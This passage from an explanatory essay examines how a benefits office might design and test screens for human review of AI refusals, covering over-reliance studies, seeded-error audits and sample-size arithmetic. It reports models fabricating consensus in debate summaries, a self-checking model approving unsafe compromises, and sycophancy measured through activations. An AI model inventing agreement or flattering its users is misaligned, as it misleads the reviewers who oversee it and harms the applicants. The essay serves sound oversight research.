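Answering first would also use up much of the time the system was supposed to save, because the benefits reviewer would have to assess each file without seeing the refusal. An office could instead require a first answer in a random sample of cases. Those answers would also show how often reviewers agree with the system before seeing its decision, which the office needs to know to calculate RAIR and RSR.

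A less demanding version has reviewers answer only part of the question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. With a form of help called Top-2, apparently a choice between the model's two leading answers, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

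The benefits reviewer might decide whether the March deposit is regular income before seeing the refusal. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that working through intermediate steps can reduce over-reliance, but that people who make a mistake at one of those steps may then reject correct advice. If the system chooses the steps and has overlooked an exemption, none of them will cover it.

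### Showing disagreement instead of a merged verdict

When an AI combines several assessments into one recommendation, reviewers can't see whether those assessments disagreed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether showing the disagreement helps by having 240 people judge used-car prices. The AI combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cases so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

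Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but people who saw it followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing disagreement did not change people's decisions. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice. They did not test such a display in the experiment.

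By contrast, in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, a single dissenting adviser made people much less likely to follow the majority. This may be because their participants saw an adviser give a different answer, while the car buyers could still rely on a combined recommendation.

When advisers disagree, people can also pick the one they like. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched to an AI's answer only 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice in 64.5% of cases. A reviewer who already favours a refusal could similarly treat the agent that supports it as confirmation.

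Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, address a different problem, in which a model summarises a debate and reports an agreement that the agents never reached. Their tool, the Active Provenance Gate, treats the debate record and the documents behind it as the only permitted evidence. One model writes a summary, and a stronger model checks whether the record supports each sentence. The tool then calculates

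provenance fidelity = sentences the record supports ÷ all sentences in the summary

If the result is below 0.95, the first model has to revise the unsupported sentences. After three failed attempts, the tool publishes a report of the unresolved claims and conflicting sources instead of a summary.

In simulated crisis meetings with severe conflict, revision raised average fidelity from 0.288 to 0.617, and the tool blocked 75% of the summaries. With milder conflict it still blocked 60%. When the same model served as writer and checker, the checker approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time.

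Thirty-three people, mostly students and graduates, then compared ordinary summaries with the tool's output for two cases. Two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. But in the deadlocked case, participants trusted the tool's report of disagreement more than the ordinary summary (3.27 versus 2.45 out of 5), and about three quarters considered it more faithful to the evidence. In the other case, they trusted both about equally.

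People can prefer an open admission of deadlock to a summary that smooths over disagreement. But these participants could also read the raw debate, so they could see that the compromise was invented. A busy reviewer who read only the summary would have less reason to distrust it. The comparison also put the ordinary summaries at a disadvantage, because the instructions pushed the model towards consensus and gave it no option to report that there was none. The study measured trust, not whether people made better decisions.

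In the benefits office, the tool should block a summary claiming that the agents had settled the question of the March payment when nobody had answered it. It would not block a summary that repeated an agent's false statement, such as that the payment arrives every month, because that summary would count as supported.

### Signals from inside the model

All these designs show people text that a model produced. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) instead describes a display of measurements from inside the model, based on its activations for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

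To find the direction that represents a trait, the researchers prompted the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a vector, v. During a conversation, they took the model's activation at the end of the user's message, a, and calculated

score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The score measures how far the model's state points in the direction of the trait, in units of the trait vector. A chart next to the chat showed the scores, either once at the start or after every message.

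The 246 participants chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its behaviour. People who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the model's average scores than people who saw none (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations), and the chart that updated worked better than the fixed one. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, although they were no better at it.

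But the researchers judged accuracy against the same scores the charts displayed, so people could improve partly by remembering the chart. One participant ignored the chart and described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative throughout. The researchers count this as a large error, but the participant may have seen something in the replies that the score didn't measure.

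The experiment had no decisions to accept or reject, so its relevance to reviewers is indirect. Reviewers might find it more useful to know whether the refusal was already determined before the model wrote the passage about the March payment. Researchers can estimate this in open-weight models, but nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they see the estimate.

### Choosing advisers and asking questions

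Some designs try to make people more active. *PERSPECTRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an online forum where users choose which expert agents join a discussion and can ask them to agree, disagree or raise questions. Eighteen researchers and students developed research proposals using both the forum and an ordinary group chat with agents. They revised their proposals more often in the forum (5.35 times on average, compared with 2.19) without reporting a significantly heavier workload. GPT-5 also judged that the proposals developed in the forum improved more in clarity and feasibility.

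More revisions suggest more thought, but none of the agents gave deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have caught such advice. Letting reviewers choose the agents may even hinder them, since people who could pick the characters in staged debates tended to favour their own side. An office might do better to decide in advance which agent must raise objections.

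A simpler addition is a list of unanswered questions. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) put one next to a discussion between a user and several models in *ARGSBASE*, along with a list of points of agreement. All 12 people who tried it said the open questions encouraged them to reflect. The study had no comparison group and no test with wrong advice, but the idea fits the benefits transcript well, because the question about the March payment would stay on the list after the agents stopped discussing it.

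Designers can also phrase an explanation as a question. The screen might show "If a deposit appears only once, does it count as monthly income?" instead of stating that the deposits put the applicant's income above the limit. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this approach with 210 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. People who received questions recognised flawed statements more accurately than people who received ordinary explanations or no feedback, and were more eager to check the information elsewhere. An office would also need to know whether such questions make people doubt sound statements.

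*Is That Clear?* (2026) notes earlier evidence that explanations and sources can make users less willing to ask follow-up questions. A question from the system could compensate if it concerns the right issue. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends such questions but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their actual users.

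### Testing a screen with seeded errors

An office can find out how many mistakes its reviewers miss by adding cases to their normal work whose correct outcome it already knows. It could take closed cases, have experienced officials establish the correct outcome, and change the identifying details. Some would contain a right decision and others a wrong one. The software would have to stop decisions on these cases from taking effect, and staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

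The errors should resemble those the system makes. Past successful appeals are a convenient source, but they include only mistakes that an applicant noticed, so the office should also plant omissions, such as an exemption that the system overlooked. A transcript that staff write by hand to justify a wrong refusal may be more or less convincing than one the system would produce, so it is better to use cases that the system actually got wrong.

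For each case, the office should record whether the decision was right, whether the reviewer accepted it, and whether they opened the underlying evidence. A reviewer who opened the bank records and still missed the mistake needs different help from one who never looked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, also distinguishes verification from reliance.

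Results also depend on who is tested. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where they saw a wrong AI label, compared with 75.5% for online participants. When people saw the AI's written reasoning without highlights, the two groups did not differ significantly. An office therefore cannot assume that experienced staff will resist a display, or that results from online participants will apply to them. Both groups did better when they saw no AI suggestion. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses a similar baseline, counting how often people who never saw the AI's advice would have agreed with it when it was wrong.

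To measure the effect of a display, the office also needs a comparison without it. Showing transcripts in randomly chosen cases may not give a fair comparison, since a reviewer who has come to trust the system because of its transcripts may also check less in cases without one. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that randomising case by case gives biased estimates when people adapt in ways like this. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

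They recommend assigning some people to have the assistance throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. Suppose reviewers who never see transcripts accept 50% of wrong refusals, reviewers who see them for the first time accept 60%, and reviewers who have used them for months accept 70%. The immediate effect is 10 percentage points, and habituation adds another 10. If reviewers who lose the transcripts after months of use accept 58%, compared with 50% for those who never had them, their checking has become worse even without the display. A short experiment would detect only the immediate effect.

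### How many errors to seed

Suppose the office wants to detect a rise in wrong acceptances from 50% without transcripts to 70% with them. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of wrong decisions each group must judge is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.7, so n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, which rounds up to 91 judgments of seeded errors per group.

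This assumes that every judgment is independent, but some reviewers are more critical than others, so ten judgments by one person are less informative than ten by different people. Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where m is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and ρ is the share of the variation due to differences between reviewers. The table uses ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, which multiplies the numbers by 1.9.

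| Rise in wrong acceptances | Independent judgments per group | Corrected for reviewers | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 732 | 74 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 173 | 18 |
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 69 | 7 |

The office would need 36 reviewers in total to detect the rise to 70%. Seeding more errors per reviewer helps only up to a point, and with eight reviewers per group and the same ρ, no number would be enough. A small office would do better to compare each reviewer's work with and without transcripts, and to stagger when reviewers switch between the two so that it can detect habituation.

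Errors should also be rare enough not to arouse suspicion. If one case in 50 contains a seeded error, each reviewer must review 500 cases to see ten errors, which takes two and a half weeks at 40 cases a day. Different reviewers should see different errors, because a result based on the same ten may depend on how noticeable those ten are.

A rise in acceptance of wrong decisions could come with a similar rise in acceptance of right ones. Detecting a fall in discrimination from 0.40 to 0.25, as in the worked example at the start, would require each group to judge about 209 wrong and 209 right decisions, before any correction for differences between reviewers. Many offices could test only for large effects, and a non-significant result would not prove their display harmless.

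### The cost of more doubt

Most designs that reduce over-reliance risk increasing under-reliance, which means rejecting advice when it is right. Suppose a redesigned screen lowers acceptance of wrong decisions from 70% to 50% and of right ones from 95% to 90%. If the system is right 80% of the time, reviewers catch 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and overturn 40 more sound decisions. If it is right 95% of the time, they catch 10 more mistakes but overturn about 48 more sound decisions. In the second case, an office should use the new screen only if it considers a missed mistake almost five times as bad as a wrong override.

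Bo and colleagues point out that the right priority depends on the task. A benefits office may well accept this drawback to protect households from losing their income. It can also reduce the drawback by giving reviewers more than two options. Most experiments make people either accept or reject the advice, but a benefits reviewer can also ask for more documents. If the refusal was sound, the request takes some time and leaves the refusal in place.

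The office could also limit the extra steps to cases where they are most likely to help. A 30-second wait on each of 40 cases takes 20 minutes a day, while a wait on only the five least certain cases takes two and a half minutes. But the system's worst mistakes may be among its high-confidence decisions, so a random sample of those should get the extra steps too.

### What applicants need

Refused applicants may lack a way to use what they know about their own cases, but they don't need to be slowed down. In the experiment about Kim's loan, the right to appeal, not the explanation, made the procedure seem fairer.

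A full transcript may be less useful to the applicant than a short list of the facts behind the refusal, a way to correct each one, and access to a person with the authority to change the decision. Even better, the office could ask about the March deposit before it decides, much as the arbitration service lets the parties correct its summaries.

An office can test these arrangements too, although it should not send false refusals to real applicants. It could re-examine a random sample of refusals and compare how often people appeal the wrong and the correct ones. If a new letter halves appeals against both, it has discouraged people without helping them judge their own case. A better letter would lead more of the wrongly refused applicants to appeal, even if total appeals also rose.
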